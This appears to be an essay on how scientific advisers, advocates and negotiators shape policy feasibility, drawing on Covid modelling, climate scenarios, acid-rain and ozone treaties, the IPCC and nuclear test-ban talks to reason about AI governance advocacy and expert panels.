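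Advisers can study radical options without choosing the policy. According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), SAGE's role is to advise, and balancing competing considerations is a job for elected politicians. Ferguson agrees, and argues that scientists with an official advisory role shouldn't campaign for particular policies because they have no more democratic right than other citizens to decide. He adds that governments may find it hard to trust someone who advises them in private while also pressing for a policy. He accepts that other scientists may feel a moral duty to speak out when time is short.

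Edmunds's account shows a gap in this division of labour. A scientist who neglects an option because it seems politically unacceptable has also made a political judgement, but one that is harder to see than a campaign because the only sign of it is the option's absence from a technical report.

### Who thought the public would not comply

The guess about politicians was hard to separate from a guess about the public. *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, which two House of Commons committees published in October 2021, described a widespread view that the public wouldn't accept a long lockdown. It is hard to establish whose view this was.

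Whitty warned at a press conference on 9 March 2020 that people might become fatigued if restrictions began too early, an idea that became known as "behavioural fatigue". Within days, hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, later told MPs that the government had received clear advice that people would put up with a lockdown only for a limited period. Members of SPI-B, including the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Susan Michie, denied that the group had said this.

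According to Hallett, nobody was clearly accountable for this advice. SPI-B was one of several teams working on behaviour, as the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own, including the Behavioural Insights Team. SPI-B had also lost its role in communications, because the government considered that an operational matter. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said links between the modellers and SPI-B were "non-existent initially". The modellers were therefore deciding how much time to spend on modelling a lockdown without regular contact with the group best placed to say whether the public would obey one.

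Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, criticise the inquiry for not exploring why people accepted behavioural fatigue so uncritically. One possible reason is that nobody had to defend the idea, because each group could assume another had done the research.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance during the first lockdown. This refutes the claim that the public would refuse a lockdown, but it is a weaker test of the claim that people would tire of one after some months. Later behaviour is hard to interpret because people also faced confusing rules and reports that ministers and advisers had broken them.

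Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that scientists can predict very little about how people will behave in an epidemic, so modellers had reason to label any assumption about compliance as a guess. A modeller could have explained in two sentences that the group had not studied a national lockdown in detail because it doubted that people would comply, and where that doubt came from. Somebody from SPI-B could then have challenged the explanation in February. An AI safety researcher who drops licensing from a paper because "Congress would never pass it" could likewise state that reason and its source.

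### Keeping a climate goal within reach

Critics of climate modelling accuse expert advisers of keeping a goal looking attainable because politicians didn't want to give it up. That would be the opposite error from neglecting an option that politicians might reject.

Oliver Geden, a German climate policy researcher, argued in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, published in the journal Nature in 2015, that advisers were giving in to political demand for good news. Governments had agreed to keep global warming below 2°C. Emissions kept rising, yet advisers went on reporting that the goal was within reach if governments acted now. Geden argued that they could do so only by changing their models' assumptions, above all by assuming that people would later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. He urged advisers to defend their findings, however unwelcome.

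A simplified carbon budget shows how much work this assumption can do. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it passes 2°C, and currently emits 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over T years, the total is half the starting rate multiplied by T:

40 × T / 2 = 1,000, so T = 50 years

If we assume that people will later remove 500 billion tonnes, the world can emit 1,500 billion tonnes first, and T rises by 25 years to 75. The assumption doesn't require ministers to do anything today.

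Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist, found in 2015 that 344 of 400 published scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 2°C assumed large-scale carbon removal. The following year, in *The trouble with negative emissions*, Anderson and Glen Peters called such reliance "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". Most scenarios relied on growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which nobody had done on anything like the necessary scale. If this method failed, the extra emissions would already be in the air. Anderson and Peters also thought few policymakers understood how heavily the scenarios depended on carbon removal.

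Modellers already had a partial answer to this. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the UN climate panel's work on cutting emissions, and Martin Kowarsch compared expert advisers to mapmakers. Advisers lay out several routes, with the costs and risks of each, and politicians choose. On this view, if a government asks how the world could stay below 2°C of warming, a modeller should look for any route that would achieve it, and finding one doesn't mean that anyone will follow it.

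Other modellers responded by testing the assumption. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues called in 2017 for an open discussion of carbon removal, and in 2018 published scenarios for the stricter 1.5°C goal that relied on changes such as different diets and faster electrification. These changes greatly reduced the need for carbon removal but didn't eliminate it. A modeller who rejected carbon removal as unrealistic would have had to assume something else that might also be unrealistic, such as a rapid change in what billions of people eat.

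The modellers have a good reply to the accusation of bad faith, because they published their assumptions and anyone could count them, as Anderson did. Their reply to the complaint about what policymakers understood is weaker. Negotiators could question scientists in the UN's formal climate dialogues, but a politician who read only that 2°C was "still possible" wouldn't know that the modelled route to it depended on an industry that didn't yet exist.

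In both cases, the experts could have reported the technical result and the political judgement separately. The Covid modellers could have estimated the effects of a lockdown and added that they doubted any government would order one. Climate modellers could have stated the amount of carbon removal in the same sentence as the claim that the goal was attainable. A policymaker who disagreed with the political judgement could then still have used the technical result.

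### How much to say about AI risk

People who take AI proposals to governments face a similar choice about which reasons to give. Many of them think that advanced AI could escape human control and kill a large share of humanity. They disagree about whether to tell officials so, or to ask for something modest and justify it on grounds the officials already accept.

One argument for modest proposals is that they help advocates keep their access to policymakers. The Center for AI Policy got further with congressional staffers by discussing audits than by discussing a pause. A team that keeps getting invited back can raise harder subjects later, and a small reporting rule gives the government some of the staff and information it would need for a stricter one. Some measures also don't require officials to accept the more frightening arguments about AI. An official who cares only about cyberattacks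 can have good reasons to want AI companies to report security breaches.

The audience also matters. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, observed after the 2026 AI summit in Delhi that global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Many in those circles hear the term as an American imperialist idea. An advocate who opens with it may alienate listeners for reasons unrelated to the evidence, though Ball also changed some minds in Delhi.

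Against this, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI risk, argued in 2026 that self-censorship had become a serious problem in the field. The main example was a joint submission to an international consultation from around ten civil society organisations. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines", things that nobody should let AI do. Yet the final text referred several times to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" without naming a specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters saw the submission as a way to open discussions, and feared that if they named a risk senior officials didn't believe in, the officials would dismiss the whole letter without reading the rest. CeSIA pushed for the text to name the risks, but after two weeks of back and forth it declined to sign and sent its own submission naming them.

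Like the Covid modellers, the drafters may have guessed correctly, but they chose a course that gave them no way to find out. Officials can't object to a risk that the letter doesn't mention. A friendly reply would only confirm what the drafters presumably already knew, that officials dislike unacceptable risks.

CeSIA had made similar choices itself. Someone persuaded it to take the page about risks off its website, and the red lines campaign removed a detailed explanation of the risks from its FAQ. CeSIA's head now thinks both were mistakes.

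It is harder to tell how common self-censorship is. CeSIA searched the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found that fewer than 1 per cent discussed AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The search matched exact phrases, and a reader who looked for the broader idea of losing control of AI found it in about 7 per cent. CeSIA's head sees the low figure as a sign of self-censorship, but many of the organisations that write to the UN about AI probably care mainly about jobs, discrimination or access to technology and aren't hiding anything. The joint letter is better evidence of self-censorship because the people behind it took catastrophic risks seriously in private.

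Besides preventing feedback, silence leaves officials unable to give priority to a danger that nobody has described to them. If they adopt a rule without knowing what it is for, nobody in the department can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. Silence can also keep the Overton window from moving, because each organisation sees the others avoiding the subject and concludes that raising it must be dangerous. The window has moved anyway, and by mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. A guess about Congress from 2023 is therefore probably out of date.

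The head of CeSIA concedes that the drafters of the joint letter were thoughtful people making "a defensible bet about a specific audience", and that it can make sense not to be blunt at a first meeting, particularly if the recommendation doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk. The head also acknowledges that CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because people there see it as a serious organisation, and that pure advocacy groups can gain only limited influence in international institutions. The head is urging donors to fund the kind of work CeSIA does, and so has an interest in the outcome.

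After these concessions, the two sides disagree less about the first meeting than about the later ones. An advocate may start modestly and plan to raise the main risk at the third meeting. If there is still some reason to wait when that meeting comes, policymakers will have heard only the modest opening.

### What a hidden purpose does to feedback

The quality of the feedback depends on what the advocate tailors. A researcher who wants a licensing regime might ask only for a register of large training runs and say openly that it would be a first step. The register would be less useful than licensing but perhaps easier to pass, and the feedback would be sound because the staffer could react to both the register and the plan behind it.

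A researcher who conceals a proposal's purpose gets worse feedback, even from a helpful staffer. Suppose the researcher says the register is there to protect consumers, when the real worry is that a company might lose control of a model during training or internal testing. The staffer sensibly suggests exempting models the company hasn't yet sold to anyone. That would make the bill easier to pass and wouldn't harm consumers, but it would exempt the models the researcher is worried about. The researcher then has to either accept a change that defeats the proposal's purpose or invent a reason to refuse it.

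An advocate can avoid this without mentioning extinction. They only need to say that the register has to cover models before release, because some of the dangers arise during development. Officials can then work out which changes are acceptable, and ask if they want to know more.

### Whether different organisations can take different roles

CeSIA's head suggests that organisations could divide the work, as they do in mature policy fields. Some would speak bluntly from outside, while others would keep their access to policymakers and offer technical help. This would answer Ferguson's worry about trust, because the person advising a minister in private wouldn't also be campaigning in public.

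AI Safety Connect, which holds side events at the international AI summits, invites researchers who describe the danger without softening it. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.999 per cent. The hosts can let officials hear that figure without endorsing it. The head of CeSIA says some policymakers left shaken, but that is an impression and doesn't show what they did next. ControlAI is similarly blunt with parliamentarians, and the signatures it has gathered in Britain suggest that a minority of legislators will tolerate bluntness.

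The division of labour fails if no organisation takes the blunt role. Every organisation has reasons to prefer being respectable, and a small field may not have enough people for both jobs. CeSIA's head guesses that about five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. When ten organisations sign one cautious letter, they send one message where they could have sent several different ones. In that consultation, officials received a blunt submission alongside the cautious one only because CeSIA refused to sign.

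The cautious organisations also have to be honest when asked. An official who has just heard a frightening talk may well ask a respectable think tank whether any of it is true. If the think tank's staff believe that it is but change the subject, they have undone the other group's work. If the official later learns what they really thought, their technical advice may lose credibility too.

Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows the risk of advisers being candid only in private. Ferguson's emails to colleagues and officials were forthright about the government's lack of urgency, while SAGE's formal papers gave a central position in response to narrow questions. Counsel to the inquiry pointed out that the government published SAGE's papers but nobody published the emails. Ferguson said the formal meetings were not open debates about strategy until much later. An outsider or minister who relied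 on the formal papers would have missed how worried some of the advisers were.

The division does not extend to research either. An advocate can leave licensing out of a meeting, and the paper on licensing will still be there for another advocate to use next year. But if researchers never work out how licensing would operate because they assume no legislature wants it, a government that suddenly does want it will have nothing to adopt. Britain was close to that position in March 2020. Tailoring does much less damage in the meeting than in the analysis, provided someone else can bring up what the advocate left out.

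Blunt and cautious groups can both be right about their own part of the work, as long as the blunt message reaches the same officials and the cautious groups don't deny it. It would also help if they asked for the same thing. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons united hundreds of organisations behind a single demand, and CeSIA's head would like AI groups to converge in the same way. Two groups could urge a staffer to support the same licence, one because of extinction risk and the other because of cyberattacks.

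It is still unclear whether blunt talk makes officials more receptive to the cautious groups or leads them to dismiss the whole field. Advocates have strong opinions about this, mostly from meetings in which they tried only one approach. They could test it by randomly choosing which offices hear the blunt version first, as the American campaign group did when it randomly described its members as donors or constituents. They would then offer every office the same clause and compare, between the two sets of offices, how many agreed to a second meeting and how many asked for changes to the text.

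## How experts and negotiators worked together on air pollution, ozone and climate

Britain's pandemic modellers had to guess what ministers would accept. In the talks on European acid rain, governments instead gave modellers some of their political limits as numbers, and the modellers calculated what those limits would cost and how much damage they would prevent. Governments have also worked with experts for decades on the ozone layer and the climate, though they organised the work differently and had mixed results.

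### Acid rain and critical loads

Sulphur dioxide from power stations can drift across several borders before it falls as acid rain. In the 1970s, eleven countries joined a project that produced "blame matrices", tables of how much of each country's pollution landed in the others. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how this led to the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. In 1985, many of its members promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. That figure was mainly a political compromise. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that the members chose it without a model that combined costs and damage.

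A flat 30 per cent cut took no account of where the sulphur fell. In 1988, the convention's governing body decided to base the next talks on critical loads, the most pollution that ecosystems can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. Soil formed from limestone neutralises much more acid than soil formed from granite, so the same rain can kill the fish in one lake and leave another unharmed. The governing body asked every member to map its own critical loads, and the Netherlands wrote the manuals and set up a network of mappers. Grennfelt and colleagues consider that network crucial to the acceptance of critical loads. This makes sense, since a government will find it harder to dismiss a map its own scientists drew.

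The main model that used these maps was RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began building it in 1983 with researchers from many countries and money from scientific organisations on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Hordijk and Amann, who both led work on RAINS, argue in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (2007) that this international backing protected it from the suspicion that a purely Russian or Swedish model would have met.

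RAINS can calculate the effects of a given plan, or it can search for the cheapest plan that meets a set of targets. The search has this form:

minimise Σ cᵢ(Eᵢ), so that bⱼ + Σ tᵢⱼEᵢ ≤ Lⱼ for every square j on the map

Eᵢ is how much sulphur region i emits, cᵢ(Eᵢ) is the cost of reducing its emissions to that level, and tᵢⱼ is the share of its sulphur that falls on square j. bⱼ is the background sulphur from other sources, and Lⱼ is the most sulphur the plan allows to fall on the square. Scientists and engineers estimate the costs and how sulphur moves through the air. Negotiators can choose Lⱼ, so politics enters the calculation mainly there.

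Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake receives 30 per cent of A's sulphur and 10 per cent of B's, a total of 40 units, but can bear only 20. If both countries halve their emissions, a total cut of 100 units, the lake gets 15 + 5 = 20 units. If A cuts alone, it needs to cut only 67 units, because 0.3 × 33 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 20. Cutting only in A therefore takes a third less cutting overall, but A pays for all of it.

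### Negotiating the sulphur limits

Negotiators had planned to follow the 30 per cent cut with a uniform 60 per cent cut. Hordijk and Amann estimate that targeting the cuts instead saved several billion euros a year. They acknowledge that governments found the change hard to accept because the uniform plan looked fairer and targeted cuts can distort competition.

In 1992, a working group under the convention asked IIASA to explore several ways of cutting emissions by 2000. Amann, Bertok and colleagues (1992), in *Strategies for reducing sulfur dioxide emissions in Europe*, presented eleven scenarios at the group's June meeting in the Netherlands. Six are shown below, with costs in 1985 German marks.

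| Scenario | Cut in emissions since 1980 | Cost per year | Ecosystems above critical load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close 30% of the gap to critical loads | 31% | 8.3 billion | 28% |
| Countries' existing plans | 39% | 15.4 billion | 22% |
| Countries' own target loads, plus existing plans | 61% | 33.2 billion | 8% |
| No more than 1.5 times the critical load | 73% | 45.5 billion | 5% |
| Common spending rules, ignoring where sulphur falls | 84% | 51.8 billion | 5% |
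| Every available technology | 88% | 84.4 billion | 4% |

The common spending rules protected the same share of ecosystems as the limit of 1.5 times the critical load, but cost 6.3 billion marks a year more. This was a strong argument for targeting.

The target loads brought governments' political limits into the model. Eleven countries had submitted the amounts of sulphur they would tolerate on their own land. Ideally, a country would start from critical loads and adjust them for political and economic considerations. Some of the figures were unofficial, and Finland revised its own in late May, days before the meeting. Meeting these targets would have cost Europe about 0.27 per cent of its economic output.

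Amann and colleagues also broke the results down by country. To meet the target loads, Britain would have had to cut its emissions by 69 per cent instead of the 47 per cent it planned. Romania had submitted no target, yet it would have paid 1.36 per cent of its output, about five times the European average. In the Netherlands, 95 per cent of ecosystems would still have been above their critical loads. A negotiator could see from these tables which governments were likely to object and what the plan would cost each.

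The least ambitious scenario would have closed 30 per cent of the gap between the sulphur that fell on each place in 1990 and what that place could bear. Countries already planned to achieve more than that, so the scenario was useless. Amann and colleagues reported that a bigger reduction, of about 50 per cent, would be needed to improve on those plans. By July 1993, the proposal under negotiation was to close 60 per cent of the gap, according to a British minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1993).

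For a forest that received 2 grams of sulphur per square metre in 1990 and could bear 0.5 grams, closing 60 per cent of the gap means a new limit of:

2 − 0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.1 grams

Every place over its critical load would get the same proportional improvement. This probably restored some of the apparent fairness of a uniform cut, although countries' costs still varied widely.

The model's results for each country then went back to governments, and the minister said that Britain was still considering its own figures. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosted the talks. UNECE's *Report of the 9th session* (March 1993) contains a first draft of the treaty. Negotiators had revised it by June, and the heads of delegations wrote another version in November. Governments signed the final text in Oslo in June 1994.

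According to Hordijk and Amann, the 1994 *Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions* was one of the RAINS model's scenarios "with minor alterations". That scenario would leave 7 per cent of ecosystems above their critical loads, compared with 30 per cent in 1990. But the protocol's national ceilings are only "a first step", and any country that accepted less than its calculated share of the 60 per cent goal must "make every effort to undertake revised obligations". Members also agreed to keep commissioning new model calculations, to finish a first review in 1997, and to start talks on further cuts within a year of that review.

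Nobody can enforce a commitment to "every effort", but the treaty publicly recorded the gap between what the analysis called for and what governments would accept, and set a date to revisit it. A legislature that creates a register of large AI training runs because it won't yet require licences could do the same by stating in the law what the register is meant to lead to and when to review it.

### How much the model achieved

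European emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by 80 per cent or more since their peak, according to Grennfelt and colleagues. Not all of this decline was due to the model and the treaties. In *Acid Lessons?*, Wettestad (1996) examined four countries and concluded that the convention had not contributed very much to their cuts. Britain had been through an industrial recession, the Netherlands had switched to natural gas, and Norway was burning less heavy oil. Germany cut emissions through environmental regulation, but mainly because its public was alarmed about dying forests. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only when industry collapsed around 1990.

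Wettestad wrote less than two years after the Oslo signing, so his findings mostly concern the earlier agreements, which relied much less on modelling. There is fairly strong evidence that RAINS changed what governments agreed to, but it is much harder to show that the agreement then affected their emissions.

There is also a dispute about how neutral the analysis was. Patt (1998), in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, found that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political decisions as cost-benefit analysis, which policymakers had also tried, although for a while people saw critical loads as more reliable and less dependent on values. One political decision was what share of ecosystems to protect. Five of the eleven scenarios from 1992 started from limits that would protect all but the most sensitive 5 per cent of ecosystems in each square of the map, while two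 used limits that guaranteed protection for only half. Soil measurements cannot determine which share is right. The appearance of neutrality may have helped governments agree, but it also meant that fewer people argued about these choices.

The next agreement, signed in Gothenburg in 1999, shows that good modelling doesn't guarantee an ambitious result. It covered four pollutants. According to UNECE's record of one meeting, modellers had done most of what they could. Politicians still had to decide how ambitious to be and who should pay. AirClim, a Swedish campaign group, complains in *Lower the ceilings* that countries in effect set their own limits, mostly at the levels they already expected to reach by 2010. Hordijk and Amann, however, call the agreement "even more ambitious" than the Oslo one. These assessments can both be right, because the Gothenburg agreement covered more pollutants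 than the Oslo one, regardless of how strict its ceilings were.

### The ozone panel and the phase-out dates

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members get technical advice from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which mostly works on questions they put to it. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bars the panel from recommending policy or judging any country's plans. The panel can tell governments whether hospitals could do without a chemical by a given date, but not whether to ban it.

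In late 2023, members asked how to manage refrigerants from manufacture to disposal. TEAP answered about seven months later, in May 2024, in its *Report Of The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024). At a working meeting that summer, delegates relied on reports from the protocol's expert panels as they prepared draft decisions for the full meeting of members in October, according to IISD (2024), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations.

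Members also use TEAP to prepare for negotiations over funding. A fund pays for developing countries to switch to safer chemicals, and governments renegotiate its size every three years. Before the talks on funding for 2024 to 2026, they agreed on the terms of a study of how much money the fund would need, and the panel set up a task force to carry it out. Governments still bargain over the amount, but they start from an estimate they commissioned together.

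The panel's most important answers were about how quickly countries could give up CFCs. The original protocol required developed countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. In 1989, the panel's forerunner reported that they could eliminate nearly all of it by 2000, and in 1990 governments adopted 2000 as the deadline. The next assessment, in 1991, found that they could finish several years sooner, and in 1992 governments moved the deadline to 1996.

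The panel was only partly responsible for this, because scientists were also discovering that ozone loss was worse than they had thought. The first limits had also given companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made the next assessment more optimistic. Technical feasibility therefore depended partly on what governments had already decided. A researcher who asked in 1987 whether industry could do without CFCs by 1996 would have received a more discouraging answer than one who asked in 1991.

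Industry engineers serve on the panel and its committees because they have practical knowledge that government scientists lack. An engineer who runs a factory can judge whether it could clean its circuit boards without CFCs in two years, which an atmospheric chemist can't easily do. The engineer can also tell when another company exaggerates the difficulty.

The same engineers may work for companies with a lot of money at stake. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* lists a committee co-chair who is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese chemical company. AGC makes HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer. It also makes HFCs, which replaced them but warm the climate, and HFOs, which are replacing HFCs. Such a company could lose from an early ban on one product and gain from an early ban on another, so knowing about the connection doesn't make it easy to predict which way it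 might bias an answer. Consultants can have interests too. One who co-chairs the main panel often works for the agencies that carry out the protocol's projects.

Member governments tried to deal with this in 2012, when the panel was more than twenty years old, having already asked it to rewrite its draft rules on when experts should withdraw from a discussion. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* sets out a code of conduct and guidelines on disclosure and conflicts of interest, and panel members now publish a declaration every year. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, but it helps governments see whose judgement to check. Excluding industry would probably have done more harm, because few other people could have said when substitutes would be ready.

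An AI panel would face a harder version of this problem. A few frontier developers hold much of the knowledge about training the most capable models, and all of them would have to follow the resulting rules. The ozone committees could draw on both chemical makers and their customers, who often wanted different things.

### The Structured Expert Dialogue and the 1.5°C goal

At a UN conference in 2010, governments adopted the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C and decided to review periodically whether it was strict enough. More than two-thirds of the countries in the UN climate convention wanted a limit of 1.5°C instead, and the review gave them another chance to argue for it.

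For the first review, from 2013 to 2015, governments set up the Structured Expert Dialogue. It brought more than 70 experts together with negotiators over four sessions, which lasted 34.5 hours in total, according to the *Final report of the structured expert dialogue on the 2013−2015 review* (Fischlin and Zou, 2015). Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist, and Zou Ji, a Chinese climate policy researcher, ran the sessions. Governments submitted questions and suggested which sources the experts should consider next. The dialogue was meant to support the negotiators' own working group and protect the scientific integrity of the review, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Summary of the SED*.

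The dialogue changed how many negotiators talked about the 2°C goal. They had often treated it as a "guardrail", assuming that any warming below 2°C was safe. Climate Action Network's *Know Your Limits* (2015) reports that the experts found this idea inadequate and concluded that governments should treat the goal as a "defence line" and set it as low as possible. AirClim's *1.5°C target adequate for Paris agreement* notes that the dialogue also found that the risks rise significantly between 1.5 and 2°C. Both groups were campaigning for stronger climate action, but they were summarising an official report that anyone could check.

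The secretariat published that report in early May 2015. On 3 June, an alliance of small island states used the report's findings in text it proposed for the next negotiating conclusions (AOSIS 2015). In December, governments agreed in Paris to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The wording reflects what each side would accept, since it added 1.5°C as an aim but kept the 2°C figure.

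Small island states had been calling for 1.5°C for years, so the dialogue can't have created the demand. Shortly before the decision, it gave them a record of expert answers that other governments had helped to produce. The secretariat added that the findings "do not take precedence" over the main UN climate science report, so governments that disliked them could still cite that caveat.

The experts were much clearer about how dangerous 2°C of warming would be than about whether governments would prevent it, and critics were already accusing climate modellers of political optimism. The feedback loop between experts and negotiators helped to change the goal, but the Paris Agreement left each country to choose its own emission cuts. No treaty body worked out each country's share, whereas the sulphur negotiators had used RAINS to do so.

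### Approving climate summaries line by line

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, governments agree on the outline of each report before scientists write it. When the report is finished, government delegates meet the authors for about a week to go through the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence. The delegates must approve the summary by consensus, and the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. The full report, often more than a thousand pages long, doesn't go through the same editing.

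Critics argue that this process weakens the text. In April 2014, delegates in Berlin cut about three-quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, an American economist who had helped lead the chapter it summarized. In an open letter to the IPCC's leaders, he complained that the only way to get approval was to remove anything that made any government uncomfortable. Many of the delegates also represented their countries in climate negotiations, which he considered a conflict of interest. At the same meeting, governments removed figures that grouped countries by income, a sensitive subject because such groupings affect who should pay. All this material stayed in the full report, which ministers rarely read.

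The usual reply is that approval creates ownership, because a government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary later as the work of foreign activists. Katharine Mach and colleagues, some of whom had held senior roles in the IPCC, compared successive drafts of several summaries in 2016 and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer. This is some evidence that delegates don't mostly delete things, though added words can be qualifications that weaken a sentence.

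The Paris conference had asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and governments approved its summary line by line in October 2018. Two months later, at the climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal to "welcome" the report. Accepting the summary hadn't committed them to welcoming the report, let alone to cutting emissions. Governments' ownership of findings seems to make the findings harder to reopen, which helps negotiators, but it is much weaker than an agreement to act on them.

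The approval sessions also give researchers feedback they could use more. When a government insists on deleting a sentence, it reveals something about what it will accept, and published reports of the sessions often name the countries that objected. But the objection changes the scientific summary itself. In the sulphur talks, governments could submit a lenient target load without altering the critical load next to it, so anyone could still compare the two. Designers of AI panels modelled on the IPCC could keep the scientists' text intact and publish governments' objections alongside it.

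### The conditions these cases share, and AI

All three exchanges had a measurable quantity, a standing treaty and repeated rounds of questions. In the sulphur and ozone cases, companies could also switch to affordable substitutes. It is easy to trace how each of these conditions helped, but three well-known cases are too few to prove that a feedback loop needs any of them, especially since governments agreed on their first sulphur cut without a model.

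Governments can count sulphur, CFCs and carbon dioxide in tonnes, and scientists can partly check the count. By the mid-1990s, the air pollution convention had a monitoring programme with about 100 stations in 33 countries, and its members shared the programme's budget of about 1.9 million dollars a year. The programme still relied partly on governments' own reports. Atmospheric measurements can also expose false or incomplete reports. Scientists have found much more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reported emissions can explain. According to NRDC, an American environmental group, eastern and northern China could account for 20 to 50 per cent of the difference.

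For AI, the nearest equivalent to tonnes of emissions is the computing power a developer uses to train a model. It can serve as the threshold for a licence, but it measures only an input. Nobody has an equivalent of the critical load, which would be an estimate of how capable a model can be before existing safeguards are no longer enough. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit that is right this year may be too loose next year. Outsiders can't detect a training run by sampling the air, so governments depend heavily on what companies disclose. Tests of specific dangerous abilities come closer to a critical load, because they measure something related to the harm.

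A standing treaty gives somebody the authority to ask experts a question and provides a meeting where governments have to deal with the answer. Without the sulphur convention, IIASA would have had a model but no negotiators to request scenarios. Wettestad thinks the convention's permanent negotiating group may have served as a "not too formal" meeting place for scientists and officials, though he calls this mostly speculative. AI has no comparable treaty. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it doesn't limit how capable models can be, and the international AI summits change their host and theme each time. A national law could fill part of the gap by requiring a regulator to put technical questions to an expert panel every year and to publish its response.

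Over repeated rounds, experts and negotiators learn what the other side can use, but this takes time. IIASA had worked on RAINS for nine years when negotiators requested the scenarios behind the Oslo treaty. Tuinstra, Hordijk and Kroeze, in *Moving boundaries in transboundary air pollution*, argue that an assessment's credibility, legitimacy and relevance depend largely on work done early in the process, and that people then have to maintain them as new audiences arrive. An AI panel that starts only when a crisis opens a policy window would probably miss the window. The ozone panel answered the refrigerant question in about seven months, which is closer to the speed AI needs, but even that may be slow when developers release new models every few months. It would help to keep a panel running between crises, with experts who could answer a narrow question in weeks.

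Affordable substitutes are the condition that AI is furthest from meeting. The introduction to *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, eds., 2004) credits much of the fall in air pollution to control technologies that companies could install without excessive cost. CFC makers could sell the replacements. Climate negotiators had a measurable quantity, a treaty and many rounds of expert advice, but in 2015 the alternatives to fossil fuels were still expensive for many uses. That is one plausible reason they agreed to a stricter goal without binding national cuts.

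How far AI meets this condition depends on the proposal. Incident reports and protection against theft cost frontier developers little compared with training a model, so requiring them is like requiring a factory to fit a filter to its chimney. A licence that can stop a training run is different, because a developer that can't train its next model has nothing equivalent to sell instead. The history of CFCs suggests that a modest early rule can help create alternatives. The first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but they made it profitable to develop replacements, and governments then found a complete phase-out much easier to accept. An early AI rule could similarly reward companies for developing cheaper ways to show that a model is safe. It would also need to set a date for reassessing whether a stricter rule had become feasible.

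## How nuclear test-ban talks directed research on verification

The sulphur negotiators had a working model before they set their limits, but when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a ban on nuclear tests in the late 1950s, nobody knew how well they could check compliance. The US government spent heavily on research to find out. Researchers had a good answer within about a decade, but by then the three governments had settled for a weaker treaty.

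Public pressure for a ban came mainly from fear of fallout. In 1954, an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill. Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect from far away. In September 1957, however, the United States set off a small bomb under the Nevada desert and no radioactive debris escaped. The test, called Rainier, yielded 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tonnes of TNT). Far from the site, the only detectable sign was a faint shaking of the ground, and about ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves of similar size.

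This made a ban on underground tests hard to accept. The Americans feared that the Soviets would test in secret, so they insisted on controls. If instruments couldn't tell an explosion from an earthquake, inspectors would have to visit the site, and the Soviets suspected that inspectors would be spies. Better seismology would mean fewer visits, so research could make the treaty more politically feasible.

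### The 1958 Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a ban was a political matter, but he agreed to Eisenhower's approach. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets expected the technical talks to be a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted them to determine whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a very senior diplomat, whereas the American delegation consisted of scientists, with three fairly junior officials as observers.

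The experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and argued mostly about the size of the monitoring network.

| Plan | Monitoring posts | Intended performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Left mainly to existing earthquake stations |
| British | 160 to 170 on land | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |
| American study | About 650 | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |

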